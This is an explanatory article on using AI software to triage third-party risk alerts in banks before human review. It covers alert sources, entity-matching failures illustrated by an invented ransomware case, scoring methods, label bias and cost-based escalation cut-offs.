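# AI triage of third-party risk alerts before human validation in financial institutions

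## Third-party risk alerts and the people who review them

Third-party risk is the danger that an outside organisation will harm a firm that relies on it or has money at stake with it. A bank may send its customers' statements to a printing company, run its mobile app on rented computers, and lend to or trade with hundreds of other businesses. Any of these can suffer a break-in, run out of money, be placed on a sanctions list or simply stop working. Banks, insurers and investment firms therefore monitor them, using both their own staff and services that send alerts when something changes. Some firms now have AI software process these alerts first. The software identifies the company each alert concerns, scores, summarises and ranks the alerts, and sometimes closes one before anyone has looked at it.

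Researchers have published little independent evidence on how well AI triage works for alerts about suppliers. Most measurements come from money-laundering, fraud and computer-security alerts, where the sorting problem looks similar but the data differ.

A third party is any outside organisation that a financial firm relies on or has exposure to. It may be a vendor, which supplies a service or product to the firm, or a counterparty, which is the other side of a loan, trade or other financial contract and could cost the firm money if it fails. Supervisors tend to treat the two separately. *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, covers service providers and leaves out financial transactions with counterparties. In the United States, the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued broader guidance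 in 2023 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It covers any business arrangement "by contract or otherwise", so a partner that refers customers to a bank for no fee can count. That wording may change. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on third-party risk that went out for comment on September 11.

A third-party risk alert is a notice that the risk posed by a vendor or counterparty may have changed. The alert is material if a full investigation would show that the firm must act, for instance by cutting off a data feed, demanding more collateral or warning customers. A routine-looking notice about a new subcontractor may be material because customer data have moved to a country the contract rules out, while an alarming headline may be immaterial because it concerns a different company with the same name.

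Materiality describes an alert and is easily confused with criticality, which describes a service. Many alerts about critical vendors are trivial, and an alert about a minor vendor can be highly material. The US agencies describe critical activities as those that could expose a bank to significant risk if the third party fails to meet expectations, or that could significantly affect customers, finances or operations. They let each bank decide which of its activities are critical.

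Triage means deciding which alerts people review, in what order, and who reviews them. Escalating an alert means sending it to a human reviewer, and closing it means ending its handling without human review. In human validation, a person checks both the alert and the assistant's proposed handling, and has the authority to overrule that proposal.

### Where alerts about vendors come from

Vendor alerts have seven main sources. The example under each is invented.

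- Security-rating companies scan a vendor's internet-facing systems from outside. IANS's *How Banking CISOs are Getting Ahead of Third-Party Risk in 2026* (2026), a piece from a security advisory firm, recommends two such services, BitSight and SecurityScorecard, because their readings do not depend on what vendors report about themselves. A scan might show that a payroll provider has left a remote-login server open to the internet.
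- Breach reports come from journalists, regulators and sometimes the criminals themselves. A regulator might publish a notice that intruders copied files from a document-storage company.
- Governments publish sanctions lists of people and organisations with whom firms may not do business. The US agencies suggest checking a vendor's owners as well as the vendor. A software reseller might pass every check until an investor on the list buys it.
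- Adverse news covers lawsuits, investigations, strikes and scandals. A local paper might report that police have searched the offices of a debt-collection agency.
- Financial deterioration shows up in accounts, late filings and credit scores. The auditor of a call-centre operator might write that the company could run out of cash within the year.
- Service failures appear in the bank's own measurements. A card processor's response time might exceed the contractual maximum three days running.
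- Vendors send notices of their own. The OCC, FDIC and Fed's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* counts third parties' reports of service disruptions and security breaches among the records a bank may keep. A cloud provider might write that an intruder reached one of its test systems and that it believes no customer data left.

These sources fail in different ways. An outside scan cannot detect that an employee has given away a password. News stories and sanctions lists identify companies mainly by name, but companies share, abbreviate and change names. Financial accounts describe a position that is months old. The vendor usually knows most about what happened but has commercial reasons to delay disclosing it or play it down. The bank's own service measurements are hard to dispute, but by the time they change, customers have often noticed the problem too.

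One event can also set off several alerts. A break-in at a vendor may produce a criminal's announcement, two news stories, a drop in a security score and, days later, the vendor's own letter. A reviewer who opens them separately may do the same work five times, or may dismiss each for lack of evidence when together they would have been convincing.

Some alerts concern companies the bank has no contract with. *Sound management of third-party risk* (2026), a short guide from the Bank for International Settlements, uses "nth party" for a service provider in a vendor's own supply chain. For example, a data centre that hosts three of a bank's vendors is an nth party. If it floods, the alert carries the data centre's name, and someone has to know which vendors depend on it.

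### Where alerts about counterparties come from

The concern with a counterparty is financial loss. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) define counterparty credit risk as the chance that the other side of a transaction defaults before final settlement of the transaction's cash flows. Both the counterparty's ability to pay and the amount it would owe if it defaulted can change.

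A rating change reflects an agency's revised view of a borrower's ability to pay. If an agency downgrades a property company, for example, the bank has to decide whether to lower its own internal grade too. Under the guidelines, any material change in a counterparty's risk profile should trigger a fresh assessment, which can cover collateral terms and limits as well as the grade. Market prices usually move before ratings do. If an energy trader's shares lose a third of their value in a morning, investors may know something that the rating agency has not yet acted on, or they may have overreacted. The Committee wants banks to set triggers in advance for measures such as performance, volatility and liquidity, so that staff don't have to argue about what counts as a warning during a period of stress.

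A missed payment is stronger evidence. A borrower might fail to pay interest on the due date, or a hedge fund might fail to deliver the extra collateral its bank asked for after prices moved. Some missed payments are clerical errors that a phone call resolves.

An exposure limit can be breached even when the counterparty has done nothing. Suppose a bank limits its exposure to one fund to $50 million and currently has $46 million. Prices then move so that the fund owes the bank another $6 million on its existing trades, raising the exposure to $52 million without any new trade. The Basel Committee calls this a passive breach and asks banks to review it in the same way as a breach caused by new trades. It also describes technical breaches, which come from bad data or incorrect mapping, and tells banks not to disregard them without proper review and escalation. An automated filter could easily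 learn to dismiss both kinds.

The Committee expects banks to check exposures against limits at least daily and says they may set early-warning levels below the limit. In this example, a bank with a warning level at 90% of the limit would have received an alert at $45 million, before the breach.

Any such alert is only as good as the measurement behind it. The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 caused more than $10 billion of losses across numerous financial institutions. According to the Committee, forecasts of potential future exposure were less than a tenth of the losses from closing out the positions. One broker-dealer had no projected collateral shortfall on that measure but ended with a shortfall of more than $1 billion. Triage can sort only the alerts it receives, and a system relying on that forecast would not have raised one.

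### Who handles an alert

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known in the trade as the three lines of defence.

The first is the business owner, the manager whose department uses the vendor or deals with the counterparty. For a payroll provider, that is probably someone in human resources; for a hedge fund, it is the trading desk. This person knows the purpose of the relationship and can contact the third party directly. IANS argues that the unit that chose a vendor should own the risk that remains after controls, rather than the security team that found the weakness. If the security team is accountable for all the risk, it becomes a bottleneck, and the department that wanted the vendor has little incentive to help.

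The owner also has reasons to overlook risks, because replacing a vendor is expensive and disruptive, and a trading desk earns money from its clients. So a second group, the specialist risk team, sets the rules and challenges the owner's judgement. Its members may specialise in vendor risk, cyber security, sanctions or credit. Independence matters most where money is moving quickly. The Basel Committee wants limits to be set and verified independently of the business, and an independent risk function to approve exceptions. It also wants independent credit officers to keep a watch list of counterparties with which the bank should only reduce its risk or do restricted business.

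The third group, internal audit, does not normally work through the day's alerts but tests afterwards whether the first two groups followed the process and whether the process was sound. When an AI assistant triages the alerts, this testing includes alerts that no reviewer saw.

Suppose an alert reports that a vendor's auditor doubts the vendor will survive. The specialist team asks the business owner how long the department could manage without the service. The owner says a week and proposes waiting for the vendor's next accounts. The specialist thinks a week is too short and insists on a backup supplier now. Months later, an internal auditor reviewing a sample of files checks that someone recorded the disagreement and its outcome. In a large bank, these three people work in different departments. In a small bank, the specialist may be a compliance officer with several other roles, so the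 owner's judgment is challenged less.

### Why firms want triage

The usual argument for automation rests on staffing figures. *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (Ncontracts, 2026) reports that 63% of organisations had one or two employees dedicated to third-party risk and 13% had none, while 53% managed at least 300 vendors. The ABA Banking Journal published the same figures in March 2026 in *Third-party risk management teams remain small while vendor use grows* (2026). Ncontracts sells compliance and vendor-management software to financial firms, so it has an interest in the conclusion that spreadsheets and small teams cannot cope.

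The survey is also fairly small, with 173 respondents, all financial services professionals (Ncontracts, 2026). The body of the report gives slightly different figures from its summary (51% with 300 or more vendors, and 14% with no dedicated staff), which suggests the figures are approximate. Almost 87% of respondents already used dedicated software or a module in a larger system, which may reflect who answers a software company's survey. The share of institutions with two or fewer full-time employees on vendor risk was 76%, up from 73% in Ncontracts' report a year earlier. That difference could easily be chance in samples of this size, so it is weak evidence that teams are getting leaner.

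The survey does not measure how many alerts respondents receive or how long each takes to review. As a hypothetical example, if 300 vendors each produced one alert a week and each alert took ten minutes to read, the reading alone would take 50 hours a week, which is more than a full-time job. With half as many alerts and half the time per alert, it would take about a day and a half. Respondents' biggest problem was getting timely, accurate documents from vendors, which 43% chose. Their other complaints included limited staff and the difficulty of automating manual work.

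Firms already do a crude kind of triage when they rank their vendors. In the same survey, 43% of organisations classed no more than 5% of their vendors as critical. A bank with 300 vendors would then give close attention to at most 15 and less to the rest. Most organisations (60%) also used a hybrid arrangement, in which a central team sets the standards and business owners manage the vendors day to day. Alerts about less critical vendors may therefore depend on managers with other work to do. About a quarter of organisations did not assess their vendors' own suppliers.

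About 52% of the organisations had experienced a third-party cyber incident, and 94% of the reported incidents had low impact. These figures cover incidents rather than alerts, and a low-impact incident may still call for action. The high share of low-impact incidents may help explain why sorting appeals to a small team, since most of what a reviewer opens will probably be minor. It also makes misses hard to notice, because a filter that closes almost everything will appear correct on most days.

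The automation that firms have bought so far does not always cover alerts. Teitler-Santullo (2025), in *Case Study*, describes General Bank of Canada, which works through more than 2,000 partners such as car dealers and mortgage brokers and managed third-party risk with spreadsheets and email until 2023. After installing an AI platform, the bank reported that assessments that had taken more than 60 days took fewer than 14. It was still planning to add real-time alerts about changes in vendors' security. The results are self-reported and the article's writer works in product marketing, but they fit a pattern of firms automating paperwork before monitoring. In KPMG's *Global Third-Party Risk Management Survey*, which is not specific to finance, more than half of organisations were exploring AI for this work and only a quarter found it "very effective". Only one in five reported the highest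 level of data quality, which is a problem for software that has to recognise companies from a firm's own records.

### How to count the mistakes

A triage system can err by escalating alerts that do not matter or by closing ones that do. For example, it might receive ten alerts one morning, four of which a full investigation would show to be material. It escalates five and closes the other five.

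| | Material | Not material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Closed | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Recall is the share of material alerts that the assistant escalates, which here is three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are material, which is three out of five, or 60%. The false omission rate is the share of closed alerts that are material, which is one out of five, or 20%.

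Low precision means reviewers spend time on alerts that didn't need escalating, while low recall means the firm misses alerts it should have acted on. An assistant that escalated all ten alerts would have perfect recall but save reviewers no work, so the designer has to decide how much precision to give up for recall, or the reverse.

The three figures can differ widely when material alerts are rare, which is probably the normal case. Suppose ten of 1,000 alerts are material. The assistant escalates 100 alerts, including five of the material ones, and closes the other 900. The false omission rate is five in 900, a little under 0.6%, but recall is only 50%. A manager told only that more than 99% of the closed alerts were harmless would not guess that the assistant had also closed half of the material ones. Accuracy, the share of alerts handled correctly, is even more misleading. This assistant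 scores 90%, while a program that closed all 1,000 alerts unread would score 99%.

### A printing supplier on a leak site

An invented case shows how an important alert can easily be overlooked. A regional bank has 320 vendors and a two-person vendor-risk team. One vendor, Corvane Document Services, prints and posts monthly statements for 240,000 customers, so it receives their names, addresses, account numbers and balances. The bank does not class Corvane as critical because it could operate for some weeks without paper statements. The business owner for Corvane is the manager of customer mailings.

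Corvane traded as Pellbrook Mailing until three years ago. The bank's vendor register lists only the new name. The register's field for the legal entity identifier, a standard code that stays with a company when its name changes, is blank. The old name still appears in a scanned copy of the original contract, and Pellbrook's old web address still forwards visitors to Corvane's site.

At 6.40 on a Friday evening, a ransomware group adds "Pellbrook Mailing" to its leak site. Such groups break into companies, copy and often lock their files, and publish victims' names to pressure them into paying. The entry lists the old web address and does not mention Corvane. The group claims to have stolen 80 gigabytes of data and sets a deadline of seven days. A monitoring service forwards the entry to the bank as one of 40 alerts that evening.

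The alert is material. A full investigation would find the bank's statement files among the stolen data. The bank would then have to stop sending new files, identify the affected customers, and notify them and its supervisor where the law requires it. Corvane's own notice reaches the bank the following Thursday.

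## How the assistant turns an alert into a routing decision

The alert about Pellbrook Mailing arrives as a short message from a monitoring service. Before anyone at the bank reads it, the assistant has to determine which company it concerns, whether the bank already knows about the event, how much the event could matter and who should deal with it. Some products do several of these steps in a single call to a language model, but it still helps to separate them because each step works only on what the previous one passed on.

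| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A message, web page, data feed or letter | A record with source, time, names and text in fixed fields | A notice the software cannot read disappears |
| Entity matching | Names and identifiers in the record | A vendor or counterparty in the firm's records, or no match | The wrong company, or no match for a company the firm does use |
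| Merging duplicates | Alerts about the same third party | One case per event | A new event joins an old, closed case |
| Adding context | The case and the firm's own records | The case plus services, data held, suppliers and exposure | An outdated or blank field counts as low risk |
| Scoring | The case with its context | A probability or a rank | A material alert scores like the harmless ones it resembles |
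| Explanation | The case and its score | Short reasons with their sources | Plausible reasons that do not support the decision |
| Routing | Score, reasons and fixed rules | A reviewer and a deadline, or closure | The right score but the wrong desk |

Software companies already sell most of these functions. Diligent says its product identifies the company under review, screens it against sanctions lists and news, and produces a triage recommendation with a summary (Help Net Security, *Diligent automates time-consuming steps in third-party reviews*). Aravo (2026) offers "Decision Agents" that guide and automate risk decisions, and says users can override them. EY, a consultancy that sells services in this field, lists triage of automated supplier alerts as a use of AI in *How to reimagine your TPRM program with GenAI and scalable operations*. None of the three sources gives an error rate for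 triage.

### Intake

Intake converts whatever arrives into a standard record. The Pellbrook alert passes through this step without error, and its record holds the name and web address given on the leak site, the time of the posting, and the criminals' claim and deadline.

Triage software can lose information when it reads only one language. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) describes software that extracts supplier risks from public documents. It reads only English, so it covers companies such as Air Liquide poorly, because their filings are largely in French. Most of its invalid results occurred because a company's website hosted or linked to documents about other companies, and the software attributed their risks to the wrong firm. An intake record therefore needs to show which company a document is about as well as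 where the software found it.

Designers also have to decide what the system does when it cannot read a page. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for bad news about a person. It logs any page it cannot parse and leaves it out of the score, so an unreadable article about a fraud trial does not affect the score.

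When a model's reply can't be read, escalating the alert is safer than closing it. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested language models on sanctions alerts about invented bank customers and counted every unreadable reply as an escalation. In a pilot on 150 alerts, one model gave a readable decision only 59.3% of the time because its hidden reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer, and Huyut dropped it. Closing alerts by default would have closed about two in five of that model's alerts for a reason unrelated to risk.

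### Entity matching

Entity matching identifies which organisation in the firm's records an alert is about. It usually has two stages. A quick search, which database specialists call "blocking", picks out a few candidates, and a slower comparison then shows whether any of them is the right one.

The quick search avoids comparing every alert with every record, which takes a lot of computation when there are many records. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) uses 114,230 supplier records, which form about 6.5 billion possible pairs. The bank in the example could skip the quick search if it checked only vendors, because 40 alerts and 320 vendors make only 12,800 pairs. A large bank that also tracks counterparties, their owners and their suppliers would need it.

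*JEL* (Ding, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2024) describes a JPMorgan Chase system, first presented in 2021, that links company names in news stories to the bank's own database of several million entities. Its planned first filter removes any company whose name shares fewer than two pairs of adjacent letters with the name in the story. This tolerates misspellings and abbreviations, but it would discard a company listed under a very different name. "Pellbrook Mailing" and "Corvane Document Services" share no pairs of adjacent letters, so if a story named Pellbrook, the filter would remove Corvane.

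The quick search returns no candidate, or only companies with similar names, and the comparison stage finds no match among them. If the bank has set the assistant to close alerts that match no third party, it closes this one before scoring, so a better scoring model would not prevent the loss. The bank's records show what customer data Corvane holds, but the assistant never consults them because it has no vendor to look up.

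Gupta's results suggest that better name-comparison software would not fix this. The study uses US federal contract records, in which suppliers report their ultimate parent company. In 23.5% of 13,716 true links between a company and its parent, the two names shared no distinctive word. Gupta tried seven ways of searching for candidate matches, including sound-alike codes, shared postcodes and embeddings, which represent names as numbers so that related meanings lie close together. Combined, the seven methods found only 6.8% of these hard links, so the other 93.2% never reached the comparison stage.

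These links are between separate companies, but Pellbrook and Corvane are the same company before and after a name change, so the percentage does not apply to renamed vendors. Both kinds of link are hard to find for the same reason, which is that neither name contains evidence of the link. The hard links are also unlikely to be just data errors. Gupta checked 794 of them against the subsidiary lists that parent companies file with the US securities regulator and confirmed 64.2%. Checking the links against randomly chosen parents confirmed 0.16%.

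People's names cause similar losses. In Huyut's test, ordinary approximate matching found every listed person whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings. Adding embeddings raised that to 74%. The remaining 26% would have reached neither the language model nor an analyst.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compiles 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Its rule-based matcher found 99.4% of the true matches, but about 15.5% of the pairs it marked as matches were wrong. The best language model, GPT-4o, found 99.1% of the true matches, and only about 1.2% of the pairs it marked were wrong. However, every pair had already passed a quick search that removed records with no features in common, and a third of the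 pairs were true matches that followed automatically from other matches. The figures measure only the comparison stage, so they don't cover a name like Pellbrook's.

The opposite error is a wrong match. Smith and colleagues describe two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and identity numbers, but the rule-based matcher scored them 0.98 out of 1. Companies also share names. *JEL* (2025), a later version of the JPMorgan work, gives the example of the car-hire company Hertz, which a news reader must distinguish from Hertz Furniture System. Ding and colleagues worry mainly about the effort that false signals waste, but a wrong match can also cause a miss. If bad news about the car-hire company reaches a reviewer under the furniture maker's name, the reviewer may close it as irrelevant, and then nobody checks the car-hire company.

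Language models tend to treat small discrepancies, such as a date that is one day off, as proof that two records refer to different entities, and they struggle when the same name appears in different alphabets.

The Pellbrook alert would match immediately if the vendor register listed former names and old web addresses, which is ordinary record-keeping. Even without them, a search that used web addresses as well as names would find the vendor, because the old address in the leak site's entry still forwards to Corvane's site. Gupta reaches a similar conclusion about parent companies, and argues that the quick search has to draw on evidence from outside the two records, such as ownership filings.

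### Merging duplicates

Suppose the register does list Pellbrook as Corvane's former name, so the Friday alert matches. Over the weekend, two news stories appear and a rating company lowers Corvane's security score. The merging step compares the alerts by third party, event type and date, and puts all four into one case for one reviewer.

Merging too many alerts is more dangerous than merging too few. Suppose an analyst investigated a minor phishing attack on Corvane in the spring and closed the case. If the assistant groups alerts by vendor and by the label "security incident", it may attach the new theft to the spring case without starting a new review. One safeguard is to reopen a case whenever a later alert adds a material fact, such as the loss of customer data. Another is to prevent new alerts from joining closed cases, though this means repeating some work.

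Merging too little also has a drawback. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* notes that its software groups risks by company, so it cannot combine identical risks found at several companies. A bank has this problem when a flood at one data centre affects three of its vendors. Three separate cases hide the common cause, but a single case may leave two business owners uninformed. Linking one event to three vendor cases avoids both problems.

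If the match fails, there is nothing to merge, and Corvane's own notice opens a new case under the new name when it arrives the following Thursday. The Pellbrook alert stays closed, so the bank may not discover that it had a warning six days earlier.

### Adding context

The leak-site entry does not name the bank. Its importance depends on facts in the bank's own records, such as what data Corvane holds, whether the bank is still sending it new files and which subcontractors Corvane uses. For an alert about a counterparty, the assistant would fetch the current exposure, the collateral and the limit.

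Sometimes the chain from alert to recipient is longer. Ding and colleagues describe a retailer, under an invented name, that files for bankruptcy. The retailer might owe the bank nothing, but their system is meant to find its suppliers among the bank's clients, identify those the bankruptcy puts under stress, and alert the credit officers responsible for the largest exposures.

Context can also show that an alarming alert is harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which concerns computer-security alerts, uses the term "benign trigger" for a case where a rule correctly detects a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that setting. Analysts can dismiss such an alert only after checking local circumstances. Vendor alerts can also be benign triggers. For example, an exposed server matters less if the vendor uses it only for a public product demonstration,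 but an outside scan would not reveal that.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that collects context for money-laundering alerts. The system fetches the firm's policies, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the relevant transactions and similar past cases. It limits the number of items of each kind so that old cases do not crowd out the policy that applies. It also removes near-duplicates and, where possible, policies that a newer version has replaced. Each item carries a date, an identifier and an access-control label. A version for vendor alerts would need the contract, the register entry, a list of the data the vendor holds and its known subcontractors.

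The routing decision depends on records that may be wrong. Gupta compared two official channels for the same US supplier registrations. Among the 248 companies for which both channels listed a separate parent, the parent identifiers matched in only 64.9% of cases, and the parents were substantively different in 18.5%. Some differences came from recent takeovers and others from mistakes. An assistant that checks only one source would not detect the disagreement.

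Blank and misleading fields are a more common problem. Corvane's "not critical" label refers to continuity, but an assistant that reads it as "low risk" would lower the priority of an alert about stolen customer data. If the exposure feed fails, the assistant should record a counterparty's exposure as unknown, because a zero would make every alert about that counterparty look unimportant.

### Four ways to score an alert

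A fixed-rule system applies written conditions, such as giving a high score to any report of theft from a vendor that holds customer data. Staff can read a rule and predict its result, and identical cases are treated identically. Rules work best for exact comparisons. Huyut points out that a rule can check without error whether two dates of birth conflict under a bank's policy. But a rule based on name similarity cannot tell a different spelling of a surname from a different surname. Rules can also depend too much on wording, so one that looks for "breach" or "hacked" would overlook a leak-site entry consisting of a company name, a file size and a countdown.

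A classifier is a statistical model that learns from past alerts and the decisions people made about them. It usually works on numbers and categories rather than full text. The classifier Torres and colleagues used for comparison took in amounts, the number of counterparties and bursts of activity, and a second version also used the network of transactions between accounts. For vendors, the inputs might be the type of source, the data the vendor holds and the number of alerts in the past month. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run. But they need many past material alerts to learn from, and a bank with a two-person team may have only a handful.

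A language model reads the alert together with the records and policies that the system has retrieved. In Huyut's design, each request contained a 291-word policy, the customer's details and the full sanctions entry, and the model returned assessments of the name and the date, a decision and a reason. The firm doesn't need a large history of past decisions, and it can change the policy by editing the text. Such a model could make sense of the leak-site entry where a keyword rule would not. But it depends heavily on retrieval, and if matching has failed, the retrieved records will not include Corvane's file. In Torres and colleagues' test on synthetic money-laundering alerts, a language model without retrieval did worse than an ordinary classifier.

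An agent is a system in which a language model can look up further evidence before it answers. Chernakov and colleagues' system searches the web for a person's name, reads the top ten results and assesses whether each document describes the right person, how negative it is, and how risky the reported activity is. It then produces a score from 0 to 1 with a written justification. This is a simple agent because it follows a fixed order of steps. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests a more open-ended agent, which starts from one security alert and searches a live store of system logs for evidence.

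An agent might be able to match the Pellbrook alert. It could look up the old web address, find that it forwards to Corvane, and search the register again under the new name. This works only if the bank runs the agent on unmatched alerts, which a cost-conscious designer would be tempted to exclude.

Searching for more information can introduce more errors. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that their system misses articles the search engine does not return or ranks too low, and may confuse people who share a name. It reads only English and gives old news the same weight as new. Averaging the articles' risk scores can also dilute a serious finding. If one article scores 0.9 and nine score zero, the average is 0.09, although the final step also receives the individual scores. An agent also reads pages written by outsiders, some of whom may want to mislead it.

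Firms can combine these designs. Huyut suggests letting a rule compare the dates and a language model judge only the names, but did not test the combination. *Architecting Agentic AI For Risk-Based Workflows in Banking* (Rigg, 2026), a consultancy guide that also promotes the consultancy's own product, recommends fixed sequences for predictable work and agents for open-ended problems. Vendor alerts include both. Checking a missed service target requires comparing two numbers, while checking a rumour about a vendor's finances may require several searches.

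### Why past closures are imperfect training labels

A classifier learns from labelled alerts, and "harmless" is often an unreliable label for a closed alert. Suppose a bank has 10,000 past alerts. Reviewers treated 60 as material and closed the other 9,940, without noticing that 20 of those were also material. A classifier trained on this history learns that alerts resembling those 20 are safe to close. If it escalates all 60 but none of the 20, the bank will calculate a recall of 100%, when the true recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

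Reviewers also close alerts for reasons that have little to do with risk, such as a duplicate alert, an ended contract, or a long queue that day. A closure reflects what the reviewer knew at the time, but whether an alert is material depends on what a full investigation would find. Smith and colleagues similarly note that analysts in their data judged matches on incomplete evidence. When a model disagrees with such a label, the disagreement may reflect uncertainty in the label rather than a model error.

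The problem can get worse if the assistant closes an alert that no one reviews and the firm later adds that closure to the training data as a harmless example. The next version then learns from the assistant's own guess. The training data should instead mark the outcome of an unreviewed closure as missing.

Automatic labelling can train a name-matching system to miss companies that appear under very different names. For JPMorgan's system, Ding and colleagues automatically marked a name from the news and a company as unrelated if their similarity score was below 0.5. They labelled pairs above 0.75 by hand and discarded those in between, which were too numerous to check by hand and too complicated to label automatically. Under this procedure, "Pellbrook Mailing" and "Corvane Document Services" would wrongly enter the training data as two different companies. The test data came from the same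 collection, so the system's accuracy of 99.9% does not account for such errors.

Better labels would require reviewers to record why they closed an alert, and someone to update the record if the vendor later turned out to have a problem. A firm that starts today may wait a long time before it has enough material cases to train on.

### Explanation

The reviewer needs to see why the assistant reached its recommendation. Torres and colleagues require a structured record with a recommendation (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence level, supporting evidence, any contradicting or missing evidence, and suggested next steps. For Corvane, a good explanation would include three facts: the old contract uses the Pellbrook name, the old web address leads to Corvane's site, and Corvane holds statement data. It would also include the caveat that the only evidence of theft so far is the criminals'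 own claim.

The system automatically checks the model's explanation. If the explanation cites a document that was not in the evidence, or gives an amount that does not match the source, the system returns it to the model for correction. The system also removes an important piece of cited evidence and runs the case again. If the recommendation and the reasons stay the same, the model probably did not rely on that evidence.

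A model can explain an alert accurately and still make the wrong decision. One model in Huyut's study failed to escalate 24 listed persons. In 17 of these cases, it correctly described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, which required escalation under the policy, but it cleared the person anyway. Anyone skimming the reasons would have found nothing wrong with them. A simple program that compares the model's assessments with its decision would catch this error.

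### Routing and the cost of a review

Routing either assigns the case to a person and sets a deadline, or closes it. Even when the score is correct, poor routing can delay the response until it is too late. If the assistant sends the Corvane case to the manager of customer mailings at 6.41 on a Friday evening, that manager may not read it until Monday, after the bank has sent Corvane another batch of files. A specialist on call over the weekend could have stopped the transfer.

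In some designs, the assistant cannot close anything itself. In Rigg's example of a money-laundering investigation, the agent gathers evidence and recommends an outcome, but an analyst must approve that outcome before the case closes. If the assistant can close alerts, the firm needs a cut-off that separates alerts worth reviewing from the rest.

The cut-off follows from comparing two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is material, *L* the loss that timely review would avoid if it is, and *c* the cost of the review. Escalating costs *c* whatever the alert turns out to be. Closing costs nothing if the alert is harmless and *L* if it is material, so the expected cost of closing is *p* × *L*. The firm should therefore escalate when

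*p* × *L* > *c*,

which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a review costs $50 and would avoid a loss of $50,000 if the alert is material. The cut-off is 50 / 50,000, or 0.1%. An alert that the assistant judges 99.8% likely to be harmless has a 0.2% probability of being material, which is twice the cut-off. Closing it has an expected cost of $100 and reviewing it costs $50, so someone should review it. Reviewing 1,000 such alerts would cost $50,000 and find two material alerts on average, avoiding $100,000 of losses.

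| Loss that timely review avoids | Cut-off when a review costs $50 | Material alerts at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

*L* is the part of the loss that prompt action can still prevent. No review will recover the files criminals already have from Corvane, but an early one could stop the bank from sending more and give customers several days' extra warning. Firms will often have to estimate *L* roughly, and an estimate ten times too low makes the cut-off ten times too high.

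An uncertain name match also deserves attention under this formula. If an alert has a 5% chance of concerning one of the bank's vendors, and a 20% chance of being material if it does, then *p* is 1%, which is ten times the cut-off in the example. Closing every unmatched alert means treating *p* as zero.

### What the rule demands of small probabilities

With a cut-off of 0.1%, the assistant has to distinguish a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. Both mean "almost certainly harmless" in ordinary language, but the rule closes the alert at 0.05% and escalates the one at 0.2%. A model that reports only whole percentages cannot make this distinction.

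The probabilities also need to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often alerts turn out to be material. Among alerts that the assistant gives a probability of 0.2%, about two in every thousand should be material. A model could rank every material alert above every harmless one and still give probabilities that are ten times too low, in which case the cost rule would close alerts it should escalate.

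Many scores that look like probabilities are not probabilities. Chernakov and colleagues tested their news-screening system on computer-science researchers, chosen because they were unlikely to have committed financial crimes. The average score was between 0.015 and 0.029, depending on the model. If these scores were probabilities, they would be 15 to 29 times the 0.1% cut-off, and a typical researcher would need a review. The system may still rank people well, but Chernakov and colleagues describe calibrating its scores as an open challenge.

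Checking calibration near zero takes many cases. Suppose a bank fully investigates 1,000 alerts that the assistant would have closed and finds none that are material. That would happen about 37% of the time if the true rate of material alerts were 0.1%, and about 14% of the time if it were 0.2%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need to investigate about 3,000 such alerts without finding a material one. At 300 alerts a week, that would take ten weeks of investigating every alert. Smaller banks will rarely be able to verify a cut-off this low from their own data, which is a good reason to be cautious about automatic closure where the possible loss is large.

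### Cut-offs set by staff capacity

A firm may set its cut-off by how many alerts its staff can review. If the team can review 20 a day, the assistant ranks the day's alerts and sends the top 20. This is simpler because the assistant needs only a sensible ranking, not exact probabilities. The ranking should still reflect both the size of the possible loss and its likelihood. An alert with a 2% chance of a $1,000 loss has an expected cost of $20, while one with a 0.2% chance of a $50,000 loss has an expected cost of $100 and should come first.

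The drawback of ranking alerts against each other is that whether one gets read depends on what else arrives that day. An alert that ranks fifteenth on a quiet day might rank thirty-fifth after a widespread software failure, and the assistant would then leave it unread even though its risk hasn't changed. Vendor alerts are also most likely to matter during widespread failures.

The cost rule can also estimate the cost of a staff shortage. Suppose 30 alerts are worth reviewing one day, but the team can handle only 20. If the remaining ten have an average expected loss of $200, leaving them unreviewed saves $500 in review costs but exposes the institution to $2,000 in expected losses. A manager can use the $1,500 difference to argue for more staff. The assistant should keep those ten alerts in the queue, or at least mark them as unreviewed for lack of time. Closing them as harmless would mislead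 anyone who later reads the records or trains a model on them.

A third approach sets a target for recall and calculates how many alerts people must read to reach it. Torres and colleagues use a measure of this kind to compare workloads. The approach requires a reliable estimate of recall, which is hard to obtain when nobody reviews the closed alerts.

### Mandatory escalation

Some alerts should go to a person even if their score is low or the queue is full. A bank might apply this rule to possible sanctions matches, breaches of exposure limits, missed payments above a set amount, and any notice in which a vendor admits losing customer data.

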